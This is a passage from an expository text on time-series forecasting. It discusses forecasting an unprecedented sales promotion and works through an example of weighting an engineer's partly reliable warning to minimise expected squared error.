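An owner can therefore expect good forecasts of the tenth promotion, but much weaker ones of the first promotion twice as large as any before it. Announced dates alone can still help, as they did at the worst forecast origins in the tests by Dudley and colleagues. But to predict the new slope, the forecaster needs a comparable case, such as Italian electricity demand before the French lockdown, or a person who understands what is about to happen.

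A person's information can be wrong as well. Suppose that at step 0 of the running example an engineer reports that the series is about to turn, and that such reports are right 80 percent of the time. The two possible values at step 24 are 76 and 124, so the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is

0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × 124 = 85.6.

Weighting the forecast by the 80 percent chance that the engineer is right gives an expected squared error of 369, not counting noise. Trusting the engineer completely gives 461, and ignoring the report gives 1,843. At that point, even a fairly unreliable warning helps more than any hedge in the table, because none of the hedges can change direction before the first fall. The owner can estimate the 80 percent by keeping a log of warnings and checking how many came true.
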